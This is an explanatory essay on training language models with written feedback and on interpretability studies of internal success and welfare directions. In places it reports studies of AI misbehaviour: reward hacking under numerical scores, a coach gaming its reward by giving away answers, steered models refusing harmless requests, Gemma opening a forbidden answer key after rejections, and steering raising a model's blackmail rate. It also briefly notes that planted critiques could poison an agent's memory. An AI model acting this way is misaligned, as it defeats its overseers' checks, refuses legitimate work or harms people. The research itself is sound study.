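A designer can explain in words where a danger is and how to avoid it, but can't convey this with a single number. Language models can read such explanations and already receive many of them. A failed program produces an error message, users complain, and a model that grades answers often writes an analysis before it gives a score. Most training discards this text and keeps only the score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but redundant and the other compact but full of typos, that might both get a reward of 0.8.

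### Why one score teaches slowly

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group

Training makes every token of attempt i more likely if the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ, is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes eight programs and two pass their tests. Every token in the passing programs gets an advantage of 0.75, and every token in the failing ones gets −0.25. If a failing program has 200 tokens and only one is wrong, the other 199 get the same penalty. The correct tokens also appear in programs that pass, so these mistaken penalties average out, but only after many attempts.

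If all eight programs fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all eight pass. When each attempt passes with probability p, a group of N attempts gives no signal with probability

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

a formula that Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. For a hard problem with a 5% pass rate, about 66% of groups of eight are useless.

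Scoring each step of an answer separately helps locate a mistake, but Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* notes that these scores still don't explain what went wrong or how to fix it.

### Re-reading an attempt with the error in view

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the term "reinforcement learning with rich feedback" for training in which the environment returns text as well as a score. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

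1. The model attempts a question several times.
2. Each attempt receives feedback f, such as an error message. If another attempt in the group passed, that attempt can serve as feedback too.
3. The same model reads the question with f added and recalculates the probability of each token in its original attempt. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without f towards its probabilities with f.

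Distillation usually means training one model to imitate a stronger one. Here the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher has more information. Let hₜ be the question plus the tokens written before position t, and let π be the model's distribution over the next token. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( π(· | hₜ) ‖ π(· | hₜ, f) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. Training holds the second distribution fixed. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

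Reducing this loss works like GRPO with a different advantage. For any possible next token v at position t, it is

A(v) = log [ π(v | hₜ, f) / π(v | hₜ) ]

which is positive if the feedback makes v more likely. GRPO has one advantage per attempt, while SDPO has one for each plausible token at each position.

In one example, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` already stops one short of its second number, so the fix is to delete `+ 1`. Suppose that after writing `n`, the model gave a probability of 0.9 to the plus sign and 0.1 to a closing bracket, and that the feedback reverses these. The plus sign then has an advantage of log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2 and the bracket has +2.2. Most other tokens have an advantage near 0, because the feedback barely changes their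 probabilities. GRPO would penalise every token in the line equally and give no credit to the bracket, which the attempt didn't contain at that point.

Recalculating probabilities is much faster than generating another answer, so it adds little time. The teacher needs to change slowly, though. When Hübotter and colleagues used the model's latest weights as the teacher, training eventually diverged. Averaging the weights over time, or keeping the teacher close to its starting point, prevented this.

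### What SDPO improved

LiveCodeBench v6 is a set of 131 programming contest problems. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. It seems the model was trained on the same problems it was tested on, with half the tests held back for the evaluation. The comparison between the two methods is still fair, but the scores don't show how well the model would do on new problems.

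Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing software tools, where the environment returned only scores. A passing attempt served as feedback for the failing attempts in its group. Across two models, average accuracy was 70.2% with SDPO and 66.6% with GRPO. In chemistry, one model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO, but GRPO did better in biology with both models. Without error messages, SDPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

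In a third test, the model trained on a single problem while trying to solve it. Nine of the problems were so hard that 64 attempts by the untrained model would include a success less than 3% of the time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in context. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as the other two to reach a 22% chance of success. GRPO could not have learned anything before the first success, because every attempt until then scores 0.

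These results favour written feedback on problems where successes are rarest. Even with the feedback, the model could at first almost never write a correct program for these problems, so the error messages were useful without giving the solution away. But the sample is small, and it includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

### How much the text contributed

The headline result on LiveCodeBench combines error messages with sample solutions from the model's own passing attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also trained the model with different kinds of feedback:

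| Feedback | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error message | 39.9% |
| Passing attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, which came from a slightly longer run, but adding them to sample solutions raised the score by almost six points. This may be because the standard prompt includes the error message only if no attempt in the group passed, so the message fills in for missing solutions on exactly the problems where GRPO stalls. Adding the failed attempt made results worse because the teacher tended to repeat it.

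Hübotter and colleagues also tested how much of SDPO's advantage over GRPO comes from the information in the feedback, and how much from applying it to specific parts of an answer. They averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that the whole answer received a single value, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than full SDPO did, so both factors seem to matter.

### Revising an answer or predicting its critique

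*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses "verbal reinforcement learning" for any method in which an agent improves through feedback in words. This feedback can define the task, as when Eureka's language model writes a reward function. It can also guide a single attempt or change the model's weights. The methods that change weights differ in how much of a critique they keep.

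Song and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-235B, write critiques of answers by a much smaller one, Llama-3.1-8B, which then revised its answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these two-step conversations improved the revisions but usually did little for the first answers. This is a problem if users want a good answer straight away, so Song and colleagues tried two ways of carrying the improvement over to the first answers.

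The first trains the model to give the revised answer in response to the original question. The advantage is the revised answer's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right. If the algorithm subtracted the average reward of the revisions, every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0. Subtracting the average reward of the first attempts gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the model can learn from all of them.

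The other method trains the model to predict the critique word by word, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. To predict "the third step assumes what it should prove", the model has to represent what is wrong with the third step, even though this method never shows it a better answer.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Revised answers | Predicted critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
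| Shortest Path (route puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are large on the puzzles and modest in maths. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the revised-answer method did considerably worse. This is the most direct evidence here that the content of the text matters. However, the critic had about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of that content may have been knowledge the learner lacked.

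A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers when no critic is available. Song and colleagues let such a model revise its answers this way up to five times. Accuracy rose, mostly in the first few rounds.

### Marking the good and bad parts

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts written critiques of an answer into rewards for individual tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes a critique and labels phrases in the answer as good or poor, and a smaller reward model learns to do the same. Tokens in good phrases get +1, tokens in poor phrases get −1, and all others get 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these rewards to train the model that writes the answers.

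In their example, the critique is that a summary omits a writer's worry about rejection. The reward map marks "200 page unpublished novel" as good and "first time author" as poor. The scores show where the problem is, but they don't record the missing worry, because omitted text has no tokens to score. A score of −1 also doesn't specify what to write instead, whereas SDPO can raise the probability of a better token.

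The marks are also hard to predict. On general questions, only 46% of the tokens the reward model marked as poor were also marked as poor in the reference, and the model found only 22% of the tokens the reference marked as poor. On code, the figures were 84% and 71%. Even imperfect marks can help, since Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed training with a single score on summaries, code and question answering.

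### Asking for praise

Luo and colleagues train a feedback-conditional policy without using scores. Each training example contains a question, an answer and the feedback the answer received. The prompt puts the feedback before the question, and the model learns to produce the answer. After training, a user prompts the model with the feedback they would like to give, such as a statement that the code is correct, efficient and compact.

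The ideal result of this training follows from Bayes' rule:

π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) × P(c | x, o)

Here π₀ is the original model and P(c | x, o) is the probability that answer o would receive feedback c. Suppose the original model writes a clumsy program 80% of the time and a neat one 20% of the time. The critic labels 10% of the clumsy programs and 90% of the neat ones "neat". If the user asks for "neat", the probability of a neat program rises to 0.18/(0.08 + 0.18), or 69%.

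The model learns from both praise and criticism, without anyone having to sort the feedback into good and bad. In a later stage, the model generates answers conditioned on positive feedback, receives new critiques and trains on them. Luo and colleagues report that the method matched or beat GRPO in pilot experiments.

The training procedure works "without scalar rewards", as the title says, but that description fits the goal less well. Luo and colleagues prove that the formula above also maximises an ordinary scalar reward, log P(c | x, o), minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Asking for praise therefore favours whatever the critic tends to praise. If the critic is easy to impress, that can include poor responses, a weakness its praise shares with other proxy rewards.

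### Improving a text instead of a model

Feedback Descent, a method described by Stanford AI Lab, revises a text without changing the model's weights. An evaluator writes feedback on a candidate text, an editor model uses all the feedback so far to write a new candidate, and the system keeps a small set of the best candidates. The text might be a prompt, the code for a drawing or the formula of a molecule.

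In one test, the task is to find molecules that bind to a target protein. Two candidates have rewards of 5.037 and 4.236, which don't show how to improve either. The written feedback lists their measured properties. The higher-scoring molecule is more drug-like but binds less well, apparently because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would attach to the protein. The editor could therefore keep its structure and add the amine. On average, the method needed 3.8 times fewer binding simulations than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method designed for this task.

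Much of this feedback is a list of features, like the courier's counts of parcels and vases, so the advantage doesn't come only from using prose. The system still ranks candidates to decide which to keep.

Improving a text works less well when the model lacks the skill a task requires. In a comparison by Song and colleagues, Feedback Descent scored 8.25 on LitBench stories, well above GRPO, but only 5.5% on Knights and Knaves, no better than the untrained model.

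### Coaching on open-ended tasks

No test can determine whether a travel guide is well written. In such cases, developers often give a model a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have it score each answer from 1 to 10. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model and rubric to write general advice instead of a score. If a draft about Morocco calls everything "amazing", the advice might be to use varied and specific descriptions. As in SDPO, the model being trained then learns to match the probabilities it produces when the advice is in its context.

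Training Qwen3-8B with its own written feedback raised its score on held-out user requests from 78.1 to 80.0, while training it on numerical scores raised it to 79.2. On WildBench, a set of requests that neither method trained on, written feedback raised the score from 17.6 to 21.8, and numerical scores raised it to 18.4. Training on numerical scores produced the larger gain on the training requests, which Ye and colleagues attribute partly to reward hacking.

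They also suggest that advice works better because it can carry more information. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of advice could in theory carry about 17,600. They acknowledge that most of this capacity isn't useful information, and their own comparison with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, gives a more complicated picture:

| What training used | Score on user requests | Following exact instructions |
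|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained model) | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| One of ten fixed pieces of advice | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| The rubric alone | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| General advice written by the coach | 68.6 | 68.8 |

The rubric alone, with no comment on the model's answer, produced most of the improvement on user requests. General advice more clearly helped preserve the model's ability to follow exact instructions. Ye and colleagues think full critiques and rubrics pushed the model towards writing like a critic instead of doing the task.

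### Where the words become numbers

Any method that changes a model's weights has to turn words into numbers at some point, but the methods do so in different places:

| Method | What happens to the written feedback | Other judgements used |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Becomes an advantage for each likely token | Which attempts passed |
| Revised answers | Guides a second answer | Rewards for both answers |
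| Predicted critiques | Stays as text for the model to predict | Ordinary rewards |
| Text2Grad | Becomes +1, 0 or −1 for each token | None |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Stays as text in the prompt | None |
| Feedback Descent | Stays as text for the editor | Rankings of candidates |
| Coaching | Becomes general advice, then a target probability for each likely token | None |

Text2Grad compresses the feedback most. SDPO and coaching also turn feedback into numbers, but the model calculates them after reading the full feedback, so one sentence of it can affect different tokens in different ways.

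### Wrong critiques and weak readers

An engineer can check an error message by running the program again, but it is harder to check whether the model has understood the message. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive an accurate message and still attribute the error to the wrong part of its program. A model acting as a critic will miss the same mistakes as the writer if it has the same gaps in knowledge. If an agent stores its critiques for later use, a bad one can mislead it repeatedly, and an attacker may be able to plant one. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the feedback is misleading.

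A critique can also be judged by whether it helps the model that reads it. In *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a coach model to write notes on an attempt by a second model, the actor. They reward the coach if the actor succeeds after reading the notes, and leave the actor unchanged. On FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes, the actor won 7.4% of games without notes, 23.4% with notes from an untrained coach and 65.4% with notes from a trained one.

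A coach can do well on this test by giving the actor the answer without explaining anything. When the actor replayed the same map, one coach's notes listed the positions of the holes and a complete path to the goal. Chen and colleagues therefore also rewarded coaches for helping the actor on other maps, and the notes then described the game's rules and a general strategy. This improved results on new maps much more than rewarding help on the same map alone. It offered little benefit in maths, where each problem already contains everything the actor needs to know.

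Small models often can't use feedback well. When Qwen3-1.7B reread and revised its own answers to maths problems, its accuracy fell from 61.4% to 54.3%, while models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved. SDPO likewise beat GRPO clearly with larger models but only slightly with small ones, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Combining SDPO's advantages with GRPO's, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked better for the smallest Qwen3 model.

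### When self-distillation harms reasoning

On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as an improvement, and give an example in which a GRPO-trained model writes "Wait" 25 times and gets the answer wrong. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026) found that such hesitations can be useful.

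In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 100 maths problems. Its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". When it could see a full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. Expressing doubt is unnecessary when the solution is available, but a model trained to imitate these shorter answers also stops expressing doubt when it has no solution to refer to.

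To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Its accuracy on AIME24, a set of problems from a difficult school contest, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it was trained on the hesitant answers, and to 20.2% when it was trained on the confident ones. Both sets contained only correct answers, so checking them for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

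SDPO had a similar effect when the teacher saw full solutions, with AIME24 performance falling by about 40%. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw only the final write-up, without the reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that concise reasoning works when training covers a narrow range of tasks, as in chemistry, but that unfamiliar problems require a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Their account implies that error messages should do less harm than solutions because they reveal less of the answer, but these experiments don't test that, since the teacher wasn't shown error messages.

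Later papers agree that the method is fragile, though they describe the failure differently. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on maths and code. Self-distillation helped only under narrow conditions. Otherwise, answers grew longer without improving, or accuracy declined or collapsed. The strength of the teacher's signal didn't predict the model's performance, so engineers can't rely on it as an early warning.

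In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review the work on maths and identify the main failure as a gradual narrowing of the range of reasoning paths a model can produce. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes nearly the opposite problem. When the loss compares the distributions in the other direction, a teacher that has read the answer can keep pushing the student to spread its probabilities too widely. The paper reports that the student reasons better when its targets are closer to what it can already do.

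### Whether lessons help another model

Any language model can read advice written by another, which isn't true of a value function or a list of successor features. That doesn't mean the advice will help. Ye and colleagues provide a partial test, because they trained two models with advice from themselves and with advice from GPT-4o:

| Learner | Coach | User requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
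| Qwen3-8B | Itself | 80.0 | 40.0 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 80.7 | 37.4 | 22.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Itself | 77.1 | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | GPT-4o | 78.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |

Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B both improved with advice from either GPT-4o or themselves, so one model can learn from another's advice. But GPT-4o's advice helped both models more than their own did only on requests like those in training. On unfamiliar requests, GPT-4o's advice was slightly better for Qwen3-8B and worse for OLMo-3-7B on WildBench, and worse for both on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o also graded every test, which should have favoured its advice if anything. GPT-4o had read the learner's answers, like a teacher marking a student's work, so these results don't show that one agent can benefit from what another learned through its own attempts.

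In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models play FrozenLake and a box-pushing game without being told the rules, write down what they learn, and then train on those lessons without any reward. The lessons worked much better than the raw records of play. Dong and colleagues also report that it is critical for a model to learn from its own lessons rather than another model's.

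Chen and colleagues' trained coaches may be even more specialised. As training progressed, the actor assigned higher probabilities to its own answers after reading the notes, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the coach had adapted to that actor. The coach and actor always started as copies of the same model, so the experiments don't show how well a different actor would do with the notes. In the Frost Hollow, too, the most accurate signal wasn't the most useful one for the human participant. A courier's warning about a slippery corridor may be true for every robot in the building, but advice to take the corner slowly helps only robots that would otherwise take it too fast.

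## Internal measures of success in language models

Reward training changes a language model's weights, but there are billions of them, all unlabeled, so it is hard to see what the model has learned. It might have learned only which actions to take, or it might also represent how well it is doing. Asking the model is a weak test because training can also change how it describes itself. Several groups have therefore looked for a measure of success in the model's internal calculations.

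### Activations, directions and steering

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are combinations of numbers that vary with some property of the text.

Researchers often find a direction by subtracting one average activation from another. Suppose activations had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) when a task was going well and (1, 2) when it was going badly. The difference of means is then (2, −1). A researcher can measure how far a new activation lies along this direction by taking its dot product with (2, −1). An activation of (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, and one of (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the first looks more like success. Many studies use the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths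 of both vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

A direction found like this may only be correlated with success. To test whether the model uses it, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction v to its activations h while it writes:

h → h + αv

With α at 0.5, (1, 3) becomes (2, 2.5). If the direction represents success and the model relies on it, the model should behave more as it does when it is succeeding. *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, scores detection and steering separately because a direction that is good for one may not be good for the other.

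### A maze of neutral emoji

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several language models to navigate a maze of emoji. The researchers chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations. A model gained 20 points for reaching a ruler, lost 10 for reaching a card index, and lost 0.1 for each step onto a receipt.

They then averaged the activations for moves that led to each emoji. The reward vector is the average for ruler moves minus the mean of the other two averages, and the punishment vector is calculated the same way for card-index moves. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.85.

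Part of that result comes from the formula. If the three averages formed an equilateral triangle, the two vectors would have a cosine of −0.5 even without any special relation between reward and punishment. Han and colleagues also subtracted only the receipt average, which would give a cosine of +0.5 for the same triangle, but the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. Neutral moves therefore lie between good and bad ones, although the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line.

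Outside the maze, steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, express more uncertainty, refuse harmless requests and repeatedly restart their reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The punishment vector also raised the probability of words about failure and impossibility, and it pointed in a similar direction to vectors for negative emotions. Even without steering, activations on maths and general knowledge questions lay further towards reward when the model's answer was correct, including among answers given with similar confidence.

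The most important control swapped the emoji, so the model earned points for the symbol that had previously lost it points. The effects followed the reward rather than the symbol. They also held across model families, sizes and training algorithms, and largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. A numerical reward is therefore not essential, and learning which moves are right seems to be enough.

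The vectors also worked on copies of the models that had never been in the maze, and the effects appeared in models that had only learned to predict text. But the activations of those copies didn't distinguish good maze moves from bad ones along this direction. It seems the direction already existed and training connected the maze to it. Han and colleagues call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. They don't claim that the model experiences anything.

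A partial replication by Africa, in *functional-wellbeing*, measured the cosine between the two vectors in the later layers of three models:

| Model | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, early in training | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B, after mastering the maze | −0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | −0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, which did not master the maze | +0.09 |

The change in Qwen3-14B fits the idea that the maze becomes connected to the axis as the model learns. The result for Qwen3-4B is weaker than it looks, because −0.54 is only slightly more negative than three equally different outcomes would produce. Africa also warns against drawing conclusions from the early layers, where the cosine is strongly negative in every model because the two emoji are different tokens.

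### Guessing a hidden rule

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a similar direction without training a model on rewards. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash or naming a gemstone. The player has up to five attempts per paragraph and receives +1 or −1 after each. At some point the player works out the rule, and from then on satisfies it on the first attempt at every new paragraph.

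The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on these conversations. In the first paragraph that the player wrote after discovering the rule, they subtracted the model's average activation before the rule was satisfied from its average activation afterwards. If the rule requires a dash, this compares activations on the words after the dash with activations on the words before it. They call the result a value axis because it is meant to measure how likely the current approach is to succeed. A value function predicts this probability if success counts as a reward of 1 and nothing is discounted.

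On 25 new rules, the axis distinguished words after the rule was satisfied from words before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the probability that a random word from the first group scores higher than a random word from the second, so guessing would give 0.5. However, words in the first group also come later in their paragraphs, and position might account for some of this score. Steering towards high value does make "again" and "next time" more likely, as well as "bonus points".

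Position can't easily explain the results on mathematics. Qwen3-8B made ten attempts at each of 455 problems from the school contest AIME. Its activations were lower on the axis in attempts containing words such as "Wait" or "Actually" than in other attempts at the same length, and they dropped sharply around when it backtracked. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct, its activations just before it replied separated confident from unconfident answers with an AUROC above 0.75.

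Steering the model towards high value also made it backtrack less and answer "yes" more often when asked whether a half-finished solution would turn out correct. When Jiang and colleagues asked instead whether the solution would be incorrect, the same steering produced fewer "yes" answers, so the axis doesn't just make the model agreeable. On 225 programming problems, high-value steering led to shorter programs with fewer comments, while low-value steering led to long programs with rambling comments.

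Programs also provide a test of whether the axis measures success. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with altered versions. The correct programs scored higher on average, and the gap was largest, at 1.05 standard deviations, when the lines had been shuffled. Renaming every variable to a single letter produced a gap of 0.69, larger than for real bugs or syntax errors, even though the renamed programs still work. The axis therefore seems to respond partly to how normal or well written the code looks.

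### Words that training made preferable

Jiang and colleagues next asked whether training could raise the value of something arbitrary. They trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to each favour one word, such as "accordion", over others in a list, using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred word ranked highest on the value axis in 21% of trials before training, which is about chance level, and in 36.2% afterwards.

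The increase carried over to ordinary sentences, where it was roughly 25 times as large for the preferred word as for control words. It also affected unrelated work. When the researchers told a model to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote programs with fewer comments, much as if they had steered it towards high value. Control words had no such effect, and words that other models had learned to avoid had the opposite one.

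Still, the axis captures only part of what the models learned. After training, they chose the preferred word 88% of the time, but in many of those trials another word scored higher on the axis. The score also barely changed when the word appeared in the user's message and not in the model's reply.

For comparison, the researchers built a "boundary" axis. They took the average activation of the paragraph written just after the first positive feedback and subtracted that of the paragraph before it, in which the player discovered the rule. Training raised the preferred word's ranking on this axis in both places. Steering an option along the boundary axis in the user's message raised the rate at which the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1%, while steering it along the value axis didn't raise the rate. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is and the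 value axis represents how confident the model is in what it is doing, which would mean that even this simple game involves at least two directions.

### Sentiment, confidence or expected success

The simplest explanation for both axes is sentiment learned from text. People tend to write cheerfully about success and gloomily about failure, so a model that predicts text would learn to associate success with positive sentiment and failure with negative sentiment. This would explain why the functional welfare axis lines up with emotions and exists before any reward training. Swapping the emoji rules out sentiment carried by the emoji themselves, but not this wider association. The slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* likewise attribute some evaluative representations in language models more to modelling a persona, the character whose words the model is writing,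 than to reinforcement learning.

Sentiment alone can't explain the results, because a correct answer to a maths question needn't sound happier than a wrong one. Confidence explains more of them, including the backtracking and the terse programs. Han and colleagues compared answers with similar confidence, and their findings suggest that their axis reflects something besides confidence. Jiang and colleagues describe the two axes as related, but similar effects don't establish that the axes are the same direction, so the result of this control may not hold for the value axis.

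Expected success is the most interesting reading, since the models would then have something like a value function. The results for renamed variables count against a strict version of this reading, as do some results from 57,432 requests that people had sent to chatbots. Requests to extract facts from a passage in a fixed format scored highest on the value axis. "Is Taiwan China?" and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* were among the lowest. A synopsis isn't especially hard to write, but it is harder to say what would make one exactly right.

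The maths test described above used the model's stated confidence, which may be wrong. A more direct test would stop the model partway through many problems, measure its position on the axis at that point, let it finish each problem a hundred times from there, and compare the position with the share of correct answers.

### Two meanings of functional welfare

In 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* studied the subject through behaviour, using measures that include which of two experiences a model prefers, how the model describes its own state, and how positive its replies are. The paper reported a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones, and models tried to end the bad ones when they could. The measures agreed more closely in larger models.

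Wellbeing in this sense differs from success at a task. On the Center's scale, intellectual and creative work scores +1.32 and formatting data scores +0.50, whereas the value axis ranks highly structured requests above open-ended ones. Larger models also score as less happy than smaller ones from the same developer, which would be odd if the scale measured expected success. The comparison is rough because the two projects studied different models, but it suggests that they measure different quantities.

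The Center for AI Safety also trained "euphorics", texts and images that a model strongly prefers to alternatives. Training used only the model's forced choices, but the euphorics also shifted its self-reports and the tone of its replies. The researchers take this as evidence of a shared underlying state. It is better evidence than agreement between the measures on ordinary conversations, where they might agree because they all respond to the same words. However, a euphoric text about warm sunlight and good friends could have that problem too.

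Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, tested whether several indicators would move together when they made Gemma 3 27B fail. They repeatedly rejected its answers to impossible puzzles and to ordinary requests, had another model dismiss its work, and also showed it a user in crisis. Every indicator moved towards distress, but they didn't agree on where the effect was largest:

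| Indicator | Setting with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| Frustration in the reply, as scored by another model | Ordinary requests |
| Replicated functional welfare axis | Ordinary requests |
| Internal measure of frustration | Ordinary requests |
| Model's report of its own negative feelings | Dismissive partner |
| Internal measure of desperation | User in crisis |

After a neutral message, the model's replies no longer showed frustration, but its reported negative feelings also stayed high. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that there is a family of related states rather than a single one. Their study used only one model and 12 scenarios per setting, but it is the most direct test of whether one dimension is enough to represent these states, and it seems that one is not.

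### How much steering can prove

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that measures of AI welfare can't track the truth, because developers can train a model to produce any result on any measure. A person who lies on a questionnaire can't also change their hormones and brain scans to match, but training can change all of a model's indicators at once, so agreement between them may reflect shared training. Removing or adding a direction in the model's activations doesn't prove that the direction contained a welfare state, and no failure in the outside world would reveal a wrong welfare measure.

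This objection is strong against inferring that a model is well or badly off in a moral sense, but weaker against the claim that a direction affects behaviour, which anyone can test. Jhaveri and colleagues found one such effect outside the conversation. Gemma was 38 percentage points more likely to open a forbidden answer key after seven rejections than after seven neutral replies. The researchers' measures of frustration and desperation inside the model also predicted rule-breaking, even though they had built these measures from unrelated stories about setbacks.

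Steering didn't reproduce the effect. Steering the model towards desperation lowered its overall rate of rule-breaking by 4.0 points, and steering it equally strongly in a random direction lowered it by 4.2. The steering was slight, so this is only weak evidence that desperation played no causal role. By contrast, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), cited by Jhaveri and colleagues, reports that steering towards desperation raised a model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. Strong steering can have large effects, but it may also push activations to values they never reach in normal use.

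Directions can also overlap. *SteeringControl* (2025) cites a finding that steering a model's tendency to refuse can make its answers less truthful. When the punishment vector increases refusals, backtracking and gloomy self-reports together, one general estimate of failure might drive all three, or the vector might equally be a mixture that overlaps with three separate mechanisms. To tell which, researchers would need to find each mechanism's direction, remove its overlap with the vector, and test whether the vector still has any effect.

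### What a single line leaves out

Training on a scalar reward can change a model's behaviour well beyond the rewarded task. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model then became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as dividing money with someone else.

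The functional welfare axis affects many kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't need to record consequences in detail to do so. A model's position on the axis is a single number. A language model controlling the courier robot might have the same position after route A, which breaks two vases, as after route B. The axis would then distinguish the routes no better than the plain value function, which gives both a value of 2.

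The methods were also bound to find something close to a line. Subtracting one average from another always gives a single direction, however many the model uses. The maze had only three kinds of outcome, so its averages could span at most a plane. In the guessing game, every rule gave the same reward of +1, and averaging over 50 rules tends to cancel whatever distinguishes a dash from a gemstone. The rest of the 4,096 numbers may well record which rule the player satisfied.

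To test whether a model represents more about outcomes than a single measure of success, researchers could reward it equally for different outcomes, as the courier's designer did with the two routes. They could then check whether a direction in its activations at the fork predicts broken vases, and whether steering along that direction changes the route. Prediction alone might reflect what the model had read about the corridor, so a change of route would be better evidence that the model used a separate forecast of breakages when it chose.
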